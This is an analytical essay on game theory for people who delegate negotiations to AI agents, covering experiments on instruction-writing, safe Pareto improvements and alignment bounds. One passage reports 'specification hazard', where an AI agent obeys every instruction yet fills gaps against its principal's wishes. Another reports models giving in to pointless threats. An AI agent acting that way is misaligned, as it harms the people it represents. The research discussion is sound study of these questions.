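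A principal can forecast correctly and still choose badly. Suppose both agents slip 40% of the time and both principals expect the other to say "hard". Ada thinks the slip rate is 25% and says "soft", which would be her best reply if she were right. Ben knows the true rate and every payoff, but says "soft" because that is what he wrote last time. Test results would correct Ada's choice but not Ben's. Ben might also say "soft" because he hates having a bully represent him. In that case he hasn't made a mistake, and the payoff table misstates his values.

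### The same goal and very different instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra gave every participant the same goal, so differences in what people wanted couldn't explain differences in their results. Each participant wrote instructions for two AI agents, one that haggled as the buyer of a used Toyota Camry and one that haggled as the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. Participants earned a bonus of one-thousandth of their two agents' average gain, up to $4, and an agent that failed to reach a deal gained nothing.

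Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could simulate negotiations as often as they wished before submitting. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, the bad examples set rigid limits such as a maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy and an overall goal.

The outcomes clustered at zero and at an even split, but otherwise varied widely. They varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale directly. The models' randomness made some variation inevitable, but participants' measured characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, even though the agents never saw them. The wording of the instructions, which the researchers converted into numbers with a standard method called embedding, explained 63%. Using better models made little difference.

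Outcomes can vary widely without anyone having chosen badly. Ada and Ben, for example, get very different payoffs in the equilibria where they give opposite instructions. But *Agentic Interactions* (2026) also reports that some people's agents did systematically better than others' across different counterparties. In equilibrium, every brief used for a given role would earn the same on average, because anyone with a less profitable brief could gain by switching. The systematic differences therefore suggest that some participants did not choose the best brief available.

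Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an agent so that it effectively pursues one's objective. They found that it varies between people and that personal characteristics partly predict it. Some group differences, including one between men and women, were the reverse of those in direct negotiations. A person's skill at bargaining may therefore be a poor predictor of their skill at instructing an agent to bargain.

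In the running example, fluency could appear as a difference in slip rates. Suppose Ada's wording makes her agent slip 10% of the time, while Ben's makes his slip 40%. The only equilibrium is then for Ada to say "hard" and Ben to say "soft", which gives her 2.92 and him 0.92. Ben has picked the better of his two instructions, but he can't word either as well as Ada can.

An analyst could keep the assumption of rational choice by counting as options only the briefs that each principal is able to write. Any poor choice could then be explained by saying that the principal couldn't have written a better brief. The assumption can be tested only if the analyst measures skill at writing briefs separately, for instance from the same person's results in other negotiations.

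Imas and colleagues also warn of *specification hazard*. A prompt is an incomplete contract with an agent whose objective the principal can't see. If the prompt is careless, an AI agent can follow every instruction and still behave badly, by filling the gaps in ways the principal wouldn't want. Paying for results can motivate a lazy human agent, but it won't fix this problem. The outcome depends on how well the AI agent's objective matches the principal's.

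Participants stopped before finding the best instructions, perhaps because further testing wasn't worth their time. An extra $500 for one of their agents added only 25 cents to their bonus. They also had to guess other people's instructions, so poor guesses could explain some of the shortfall. The experiment is good evidence that people with the same goals and free testing don't end up with equally good instructions, but weaker evidence that they would choose badly when a lot of money was at stake.

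### Whether people choose the help that serves them best

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips whose values were private and differed between players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. The *Advisor* suggested a move that the player could change, the *Coach* commented on a move the player had drafted, and the *Delegate* moved without asking for approval. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline the help on any turn.

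Afterwards, the researchers asked which kind of help people would want if they played again. They also measured each group's gains as a share of the largest gain possible and compared them with the gains of groups without AI.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's share of possible gains | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
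| p-value | 0.888 | 0.506 | 0.033 |
| p-value corrected for making three comparisons | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The other 21% preferred no AI help. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people prefer the Advisor although the Delegate helps them more. The evidence that the Delegate helps more is weaker than it looks. Its effect is not significant after the correction, and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). The study also compares each kind of help with having no AI, so it doesn't directly test the Delegate against the Advisor.

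For an individual, access to the Delegate raised the average share of possible gains from 0.179 to about 0.207 (p = 0.067 before correction). This increase of roughly 16% might have added 70 cents to an average bonus of $4.50. A person could reasonably give up 70 cents to stay in control, and the survey question was also hypothetical.

The best choice for a group may also not be the best choice for each member. In the Delegate games, players who never let the AI make a proposal averaged 0.218, while those who let it make at least one averaged 0.201. If refusing the AI caused the difference, a selfish player would bargain for herself and want everyone else to delegate. Zhu and colleagues caution that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to refuse. Either way, the figures don't show that refusing was a mistake.

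The researchers also deliberately didn't tell the players that AI agents playing only each other achieved 0.595 of the possible gains, compared with 0.537 for people. People who trusted AI more before the games used it more. Zhu and colleagues think the best explanation is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm whose output one can't change, rather than uncertainty about how good the AI was. An experiment that told half the players about the AI's record would help to separate the two explanations.

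How people used the AI's advice is perhaps better evidence of poor choices. In the Advisor games, accepted trades that began with AI help created 3.20 units of joint gain, compared with 2.68 for those that players proposed alone. Yet players worked without the AI on 45% of their proposals. When they edited its suggestions, they made the trade smaller in 49% of cases and larger in 37%. With the Coach, they kept their first decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time, even against its advice. But each turn lasted only 60 seconds and the AI took more than 10 seconds to answer, so ignoring it left players more time. Proposers also had their own gain to consider, which the joint figure doesn't show.

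### A theory that allows for mistakes

Game theory doesn't have to assume that people always choose the best option. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the most common version, called *logit*, the probability of choosing option *a* is

*P*(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*))

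Here *U* is the expected payoff, the sum covers all the options, and λ is the chooser's *precision*. Someone with zero precision picks at random, and someone with very high precision almost always picks the best option. With two options, only the difference between their payoffs matters. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player follows this rule and correctly anticipates how often the others will pick each option, including by mistake.

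When agents are unreliable, the principal's choice of instruction affects the outcome less, so the principal picks the worse instruction more often. The table shows how often a principal with a precision of 5, an invented value, would choose the better instruction.

| Slip rate | Rival says "hard": better reply and its advantage | How often chosen | Rival says "soft": better reply and its advantage | How often chosen |
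|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | soft, by 1 | 99.3% | hard, by 2 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | soft, by 0.56 | 94.3% | hard, by 1.36 | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | hard, by 0.04 | 55.0% | hard, by 0.16 | 69.0% |

At a slip rate of 0.4, "hard" is dominant, so Nash equilibrium predicts that both principals will always say it. If each says "hard" with probability *q*, its average advantage is 0.16 − 0.12*q*. The logit rule then gives *q* = 1/(1 + exp(−5(0.16 − 0.12*q*))), so *q* is about 0.61. These principals therefore say "hard" only 61% of the time, though they would hardly ever choose wrongly with reliable agents. To say it 95% of the time, they would need a precision of about 64 rather than 5.

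The predicted results also change. Both agents are hard in 27% of negotiations instead of 36%, and each principal averages 2.18 instead of 1.92. The principals' mistakes help them because they sometimes lead both agents to be soft, which both principals prefer to both agents being hard.

This is a good partial reply to the regress objection. Even if principals often make mistakes, the theory still predicts, for example, that "hard" will be the more common instruction and that people will choose it more consistently when more depends on it. It also fits human behaviour better than Nash equilibrium in some games. In the matching-pennies game that Foster took from Goeree and Holt, the logit rule correctly predicts that people will shift towards the larger prize, but Nash equilibrium does not.

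But an analyst now needs to know the principals' precision. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten makes no difference in ordinary expected utility theory, but here it has the same effect as making the principals ten times as precise. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved that, without limits on the kinds of error people can make, the theory can fit any pattern of choices in any ordinary payoff table. An analyst can avoid this by using the logit rule with a precision estimated from the same people's choices in other games.

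The logit rule also can't explain why most people would favour a worse option. If the Delegate had been best for each player in *Choose Your Agent*, it should have been the most popular choice under the rule, but it came third, behind the Advisor and no AI. To explain this, an analyst would have to add the wish for control to the payoffs, and would need evidence of how much people value control.

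### Whether competition corrects mistakes

Another reply is that people need not reason well if something else removes bad choices. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman compared firms to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he knew the physics of the table although he doesn't. He argued that firms behave as if they maximised profit because those that don't come close are unlikely to stay in business. Armen Alchian had made a similar argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving.

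The same reasoning works for Ada and Ben. Suppose a large population of principals meet at random, with agents that slip 10% of the time, and each principal always sends the same brief without thinking about it. If half say "hard" and half say "soft", the first group averages 2.45 and the second 2.05. People copy whichever brief earns more, so "hard" spreads until 71% use it and both briefs earn the same. In the mixed equilibrium, each principal also says "hard" 71% of the time, but here nobody randomises or knows the payoffs. Nash suggested a similar interpretation of equilibrium in his 1950 thesis.

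Unreliable agents slow this process because they reduce the difference between good and bad briefs. At a slip rate of 0.4, "hard" should eventually take over completely. But if the payoffs are profits, and the number of principals using each brief grows in proportion to what it earns, "hard" would take about 95 rounds to go from half of the population to 95% of it. If a round were three months, that would be nearly 24 years.

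In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied when markets reward accurate beliefs. In their model, people with different beliefs trade and save part of their wealth. Those with accurate beliefs eventually own almost everything if everyone is equally patient and can bet on every uncertain event, and if some technical conditions hold.

An investor with accurate beliefs can quickly gain wealth relative to one with mistaken beliefs. Suppose an agent slips 40% of the time, and two investors repeatedly bet on whether it will slip. One knows the true rate and the other thinks it is 25%. If both spend the same share of their wealth and divide their bets in proportion to the probabilities they believe in, the accurate investor's wealth typically grows by about 5.6% a round relative to the other's, or about 15-fold over 50 rounds. But if the accurate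 investor saves 90% of their wealth each round and the mistaken one saves 96%, the mistaken investor ends up with nearly all the wealth. Blume and Easley also show that an investor with accurate beliefs may not come out ahead if there are events nobody can bet on.

Nobody runs a market in bets on Ada's brief, so these conditions hardly describe her situation. An earlier paper by Blume and Easley, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), is closer to it because it concerns firms. It supports Friedman when firms can grow only by reinvesting profits. When they can also raise money from investors, firms that maximise profit may not win. A firm with patient investors could presumably survive for years with badly instructed agents.

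Competition can even favour mistakes when there are only a few competitors. In the market used earlier to illustrate Fershtman and Judd's model, a firm that wrongly thinks its cost is 25 a unit instead of 40 earns 450 if its rival knows about the mistake, and the rival earns 225. If the rival doesn't know and keeps producing 20 units, the mistaken firm produces 27.5 and earns about 344. This is less than the 400 it would earn without the mistake, but the rival earns only 250. In both cases the accurate firm earns less, so it is the one that will close if the less profitable firm goes out of business.

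Mark Schaffer made the general point in *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989) that a firm with market power can outlast a rival by hurting itself, as long as it hurts the rival more. Ada could benefit more simply from a reputation for saying "hard" whatever the evidence, because that reputation could make Ben back down just as a commitment does. The as-if argument is therefore safest when there are many competitors, none large enough to influence the others.

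### Firms that deploy every day and people who deploy once

A firm that makes thousands of similar deals has a better chance than most principals of finding a good brief. It can keep records, and each choice of brief matters more because it affects many deals. Suppose the principals with a precision of 5 each had to choose one brief for ten negotiations and cared about the total payoff. At a slip rate of 0.4, they would say "hard" about 92% of the time, compared with 61% for a single negotiation. Liang and Xu point out that agents also let firms bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a person's time. Both gains and systematic errors then extend to more deals, so the firm has more reason to find the errors.

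The employee who writes an agent's brief may have different priorities from the firm. Zhu and colleagues note that handing an important negotiation to an AI may leave an employee accountable for mistakes that nobody checked for. So the employee may sensibly prefer an Advisor even if a Delegate would earn the firm more. The firm could eventually lose out to competitors as a result, but until then a model that treats the firm as a single rational player would predict the wrong choice.

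Competition does little to correct consumers' mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues contrast people who buy a home perhaps once a decade with professionals who make such deals every day. A home buyer who writes a poor brief loses money but doesn't go out of business, and may never find out that another brief would have saved thousands of dollars. The buyer also can't learn much from repetition, because purchases are so rare. Ada needed about 200 trials to judge whether Ben's agent slips too often, and at one purchase a decade, that many trials would take about 2,000 years.

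Consumers also have to work out what they want, a step that Imas and colleagues removed by giving everyone the same goal. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between what a principal fails to express and what the agent fails to understand. They expect better models to reduce misunderstanding, but people may still be unable to describe their preferences. That difficulty matters less for someone selling a house, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, than for someone buying one. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants described how they choose between lotteries so that an AI agent could choose for them. They had a financial incentive to write useful descriptions, but six wrote prompts that revealed nothing about their preferences.

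Frequent model changes are a problem even for large firms. A firm with 50 negotiations a day gets its 200 trials in four days. But if it learned only by comparing average payoffs, the 17,000 negotiations with each instruction would take nearly two years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Firms can therefore learn to avoid large mistakes before the model changes, but not small ones.

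Natural selection among firms is slower still. Alchian noted that if petrol were sold on a different road, different travellers would get through, although none had changed course. In the same way, a firm might prosper after a model update because the brief it already used happened to suit the new model. An analyst who knew how the new model behaved could still predict which briefs would do well, but the successful firms might have learned nothing that would help them with the next model.

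Some knowledge probably stays useful when the model changes. MIT Sloan describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which met in over 180,000 negotiations. The results followed some classic principles of human negotiation and revealed tactics specific to AI agents. Advice that works for both people and machines is more likely to work for next year's model than wording that suits only the current one. Published results like these also help people who negotiate too rarely to learn from their own experience.

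Agents might close much of the gap between firms and consumers. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could draw on millions of earlier transactions and give every user the bargaining power of somebody who trades constantly. A consumer could then do well without writing a good brief. But the agent's provider would be making most of the choices that matter, and if it adjusted them in response to other providers, it would have to count as a player. The theory might fit the provider better than its customers, since the provider sees far more results than any of them.

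Consumers would still have to choose a provider. Shahidi and colleagues expect people's current agents to help with this too, by interviewing and testing new ones. If Ada accepts whatever her current agent recommends, a language model has made the choice that the theory attributes to her. That agent may be no better at choosing a provider than the models in Foster's experiments were at matching pennies.

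## Results that need little or no forecast of the agents

Some conclusions about Ada and Ben hold for many ways their agents might behave, so they don't require accurate forecasts. Each still depends on an assumption about the agents that current language models may not satisfy.

### A best instruction for a whole range of agents

When both agents slipped 40% of the time, "hard" was Ada's dominant choice. It is dominant at every slip rate between 1/3 and 1/2, so she doesn't need to know the exact rate. Let *h* be the probability that her agent is hard when she says "hard", *s* the probability that it is hard when she says "soft", and *y* the probability that Ben's agent is hard. By saying "hard" instead of "soft", she gains

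(*h* − *s*)(2 − 3*y*)

This is positive if *h* is greater than *s* and *y* is less than 2/3. If Ben's agent slips between 1/3 and 1/2 of the time, it is hard less than 2/3 of the time whatever he tells it, so "hard" is the better instruction for Ada. All she needs to know about her own agent is that telling it "hard" makes it more likely to be hard.

If both agents are in this range, the theory predicts that both principals will say "hard". It predicts their payoffs less precisely, since each principal could average anything from 1.67 to 2.33. Unlike the maxmin rule, this argument doesn't require pessimistic principals, because "hard" is better at every rate in the range.

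The argument requires the agents to slip independently. A correlation above 2.9% stops "hard" from being dominant, and two agents running on the same model could easily exceed that. The argument also depends on where the range falls. The earlier range of 10% to 40%, for example, doesn't settle the best reply to "hard".

How precise her estimate has to be depends on the payoffs. If being the only hard side were worth 8 instead of 5, "hard" would be dominant at any slip rate between 1/6 and 1/2. But in Madmon and Tennenholtz's bargaining table, Player 2's dominant choice depended on a difference of 0.05, so a rough estimate might not have been enough.

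### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes nobody worse off and usually makes somebody better off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for Pareto improvements that principals can rely on without assigning probabilities to what their representatives will do.

In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

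| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Either option with an army is better for a country than either option without one, whatever the other country does. Both commissions will therefore raise armies. If both also demand the desert, there will be a war, but the countries don't know how likely that is.

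They can agree in advance that neither commission may raise an army. They also tell the commissions to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war, for example by paying them according to this table:

| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, no army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now face the same numbers as in the armed part of the original game, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

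Let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the representatives reach in a game *G*, and let *u* be the principals' payoffs. A new game *G*′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on *G* if, for every principal,

*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) with certainty

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to dominance. A principal should prefer the new game if it is at least as good under every model of the representatives that she thinks possible and better under at least one. The argument about slip rates has the same form, with a range of rates instead of models.

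Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because if Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army. So each tells its commission to play the new game if the other gives a matching instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can form a Nash equilibrium between the principals, provided the original game gives each at least what a hostile rival couldn't stop it from getting. The result therefore applies to the deployment game, but it requires instructions that the other side can read and nobody can change, which are hard to provide for AI agents.

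The guarantee also depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose a strictly dominated option, and removing such an option doesn't affect what else they do. Second, they play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent, or *isomorphic*, if renaming the options, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant can turn one into the other. In the published version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the representatives have no interests that conflict with their principals'.

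Sometimes one principal can make a safe improvement alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource, and each picks one of two projects. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal the resource, so Robot 2 wastes effort guarding it. If Robot 1's owner commits it not to steal, Robot 2 can stop guarding and both owners can gain. But the commitment changes what the projects are worth to Robot 1, and the other owner might worry that the robots will now choose differently. Robot 1's owner therefore gives it new payoffs that keep the choice between projects equivalent to the original one. The other owner gains from this change, unlike the rival in Fershtman and Judd's quantity competition, where an owner gave a manager different aims to take profit from the rival.

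### A safety net for Ada and Ben

Ada and Ben could sign a similar contract, under which a compromise replaces the collapse whenever both agents are hard, and each principal gets 3 instead of 0. The agents still have to treat mutual hardness as worth 0. If they then behave as they would have without the contract, it can't leave either principal worse off. If both agents are told to be "hard" and each slips 40% of the time, each principal's average rises from 1.92 to 3. This application and its figures are mine.

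The contract must also stop Ada and Ben from changing their briefs. Once a clash between hard agents no longer harms the principals, "hard" becomes the dominant instruction even if the agents are perfectly reliable. It gives a principal 5 instead of 3 if the other backs down, and 3 instead of 1 if the other says "hard". Both principals then say "hard" and get 3 each. If Ben would have backed down without the contract, Ada would have got 5, so the contract makes her worse off.

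They also have to agree on what replaces the collapse. Ada prefers a deal that gives her 5 and Ben 1, and Ben prefers the reverse. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can accept whichever safe improvement the other side proposes. Even the deal Ben likes least gives him 1 instead of 0.

Principals who refuse to forecast can miss good deals. Always sending soft agents would give Ada and Ben 3 each, but it isn't a safe improvement, because Ada might otherwise have got 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a similar example in which a compromise would give each side 3. If the default were a coin flip that gave the winner 4 and the loser nothing, each side would average only 2. Both sides would accept the compromise if they knew those odds, but no safe improvement can match it.

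Safe improvements can also be hard to find. If the principals can only remove options and change their representatives' payoffs, the search is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The search is easy if a contract can attach any achievable outcome to the representatives' choices, as Ada and Ben's does.

### Contracts with payments

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs improvements that don't require agents to care about a collapse that no longer happens. One of its examples uses the same payoffs as Ada and Ben's negotiation, except that each side loses 9 in a collapse. The example also has an option in which the second player concedes everything, with payoffs of 8 and 0.

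Suppose Ben's side has this option too. He would never normally use it, because being soft gives him at least 1. But the total of 8 is larger than the 6 they otherwise share, so both could gain if Ben conceded and Ada paid him. The agents' choices of "hard" and "soft" now serve only as signals, and the contract converts each pair of signals into payoffs:

| | Ben's agent signals "soft" | Ben's agent signals "hard" |
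|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent signals "soft"** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **Ada's agent signals "hard"** | 5, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

For example, if Ada's agent signals "hard" and Ben's signals "soft", Ben's side concedes and Ada pays him 3. Every payoff becomes half the original plus 2.5, which is at least as much as before. The best instruction at each slip rate stays the same, so Ada and Ben have no new reason to change their instructions. If both instruct "hard" and their agents slip 40% of the time, each averages 3.46 instead of 1.92.

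When both signals are "hard", each principal must get only 2.5, because a higher payoff would make "hard" more attractive than in the original game. The contract could, for instance, let the deal collapse one time in six and impose a compromise otherwise.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games. They also proved that if the players can trade with an outsider who bets on the signals, an improvement exists in almost any game where the total payoff isn't fixed. These results show how often suitable contracts exist, but not whether real agents would play the new game as they would the old one.

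Two other papers extend the idea. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, and it states the assumption about equivalent games explicitly. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) builds on the same framework and considers someone who can choose which game Alice and Bob play, as a platform might for its users.

### Whether language models play equivalent games alike

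Oesterheld and Conitzer describe their assumptions as fairly weak, and they may be for expert human commissions, but language models have trouble satisfying both assumptions. Choosing a dominated option is mostly a problem for weaker models. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, for instance, the basic models often accepted loss-making contracts, but the top models never did.

The assumption about equivalent games is more troublesome. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models on games whose payoffs differed only in their units. Cooperation rates shifted substantially, although the change should have had no effect, and the size of the shift depended on the prompt's language. Ada might therefore get a different negotiation by stating the payoffs in cents instead of dollars.

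Renaming the options can also change what a model chooses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models favoured an action labelled A, even when the prompt listed it second. Adding the models' own beliefs about the opponent to the prompt removed much of this bias. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues count two descriptions as equivalent if their actions and payoffs match apart from the names. The business meeting and the talk between friends were the same game under this definition, although GPT-4 played them very differently.

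A contract may also give the agents numbers that they wouldn't otherwise see. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Averaged over 14 models, the share of choices that fit a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share that were best for the group fell by 10.6.

A change like this could make a "safe" contract harmful. Suppose both agents would have been soft without a contract, but the wording of the compromise contract makes Ada's agent hard. Ben then gets 1 instead of 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a related objection, that people sometimes use labels or context to coordinate. They suggest treating such context as extra information, separate from the game's options and payoffs. The assumption then either doesn't apply or requires somebody to translate the context along with the options. For language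 models, the context might include the order of the options, the letters that name them and the currency. I doubt anyone could list everything that matters.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an improvement *simple* when every possible outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every possible outcome of the old one. It then doesn't matter whether the agents play the two games alike. But Ada and Ben would each have to get at least 5, so the deal would have to be worth at least 10 in total.

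The principals could also let the agents play the original game and change only the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls a version of this "renegotiation". Each side's program first computes what it would have done by default, and if the outcome would be wasteful, the programs replace it with one that is better for both. For any given pair of default programs, renegotiating leaves neither side worse off. However, a principal who expects renegotiation might choose a tougher default, as Ada would say "hard" once a collapse did her no harm.

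### Making an agent treat two threats alike

An experiment suggests that developers can sometimes build the required equivalence into an agent. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, consider a rival who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob would prefer a threat to burn $100, which would cost the rival the same but wouldn't hurt Bob. He therefore gives his agent a *surrogate goal* of caring about the burning of the money exactly as much as about the adverts. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

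The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money, and compared how often the agents gave in to each. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Further training on examples worked best, and a three-step procedure worked nearly as well. In that procedure, a model checks whether the threat is to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat if so, and then responds to the rewritten threat in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention burning or surrogate goals.

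The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for the extra training. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are all obsolete. In early trials, even the stronger ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this before testing anything else.

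The procedure's design matters more than these figures. If the translation is accurate, the model that makes the decision reads essentially the same text in both cases, so its sensitivity to wording does no harm. Ada and Ben could do something similar by not telling their agents about the contract and applying it after the negotiation. Each would need to be sure that the other's agent didn't know about it. Ada and Ben would still know, so the contract would have to fix the briefs they give their agents or use payments that leave the principals' incentives unchanged.

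### Bounding what the principals can lose

Sourbut and colleagues measure the agents instead of forecasting their conduct. In their delegation game, only the agents act, but each outcome has one payoff for an agent and another for its principal. For example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a seafront road, worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the seafront road. The motorway is the dominant choice, so both cars take it and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they took different roads. A passenger who prefers the view may be unhappy even if the car's own payoff is high.

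They measure four things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* (IA) is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0.
- *Individual capability* is how much of the payoff within its reach an agent gets, given what the others do. If Ada's agent aims for the best reply and slips 10% of the time, it scores 0.9.
- *Collective alignment* is how close the agents' preferences are to the preferences of somebody who cares only about their combined payoff. With the distance measure from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, agents that share Ada's and Ben's payoffs score about 0.26.
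- *Collective capability* (CC) is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible result the agents manage to close by cooperating.

Their main theorem limits the principals' loss:

*ŵ*\* − *ŵ* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*

The left side is the gap between the best average payoff the *n* principals could have and the one they get. The sum on the right covers misalignment. In it, *m̂*ᵢ measures how strongly principal *i* cares about the outcome, and *K* depends on the measure of distance between preferences. The terms in *w* are the agents' average payoffs. *w*\* is the best possible, *w*₀ is the worst in any Nash equilibrium, and *w*ₑ is the worst consistent with mistakes of the measured size. The factor *r* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs, and *R* corrects for differences in that conversion between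 the pairs. The total loss is at most the sum of the losses that misaligned goals, individual mistakes and failures to cooperate can cause, plus the correction *R*.

If Ada's and Ben's agents share their principals' payoffs, the misalignment term and the correction disappear. The best average payoff is 3, and the worst equilibrium is the mixed one, which gives 5/3. If the agents aim for best replies to each other, slip rates up to 4/9 don't lower this worst case. The principals therefore average at least 5/3 even if the agents cannot cooperate, and nobody has to forecast which agent will be hard.

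The bound can be useless when agents are misaligned. Suppose both agents care only about Ada's and Ben's combined payoff. Each then has an individual alignment of about 0.60, and the first term of the bound alone is about 6.2, although the principals' average payoff can't fall by more than 3. Yet fully capable agents of this kind would never let the deal collapse, so the average payoff would be as high as possible. In this game, the bound is uninformative once both agents' alignment drops below about 0.8.

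Small mistakes can also greatly reduce payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for any error rate above zero, there is a game in which perfectly rational agents get the best possible payoffs but agents with that error rate can end up close to the worst. A high capability score is therefore reassuring only if small mistakes do little harm in the game being played.

Their experiments used randomly generated games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, usually keeping the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. The bounds were looser in larger games and when the other measures were lower.

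They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate, but capability was much harder because it depends on what the agents could have got but didn't. Their method requires observations of the agents acting both alone and together, as well as the agents' own payoffs, which nobody can read directly off a language model. If a model's choices change with the units, it may not have stable payoffs to measure.

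Sourbut and colleagues say they don't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, but the scores can depend heavily on it. Suppose both agents share their principals' payoffs and slip 10% of the time. If Ada says "hard" and Ben says "soft", each agent scores 0.9 for individual capability. If both principals say "hard", each agent would do better by being soft. Each then gets only 10% of the payoff available to it and scores 0.1, although neither has become less reliable. So the bound applies to a particular pair of agents with particular instructions, and doesn't predict which pair the principals will choose.

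Safe improvements don't predict this either, because by design they preserve the strategic structure of the original game. After Ada and Ben sign the contract with payments, the game still has two equilibria with opposite instructions. If the agents are reliable, one gives Ada 5 and Ben 3, and the other gives Ada 3 and Ben 5. An analyst could be sure that both principals are better off with the contract without knowing which of them will send the hard agent.
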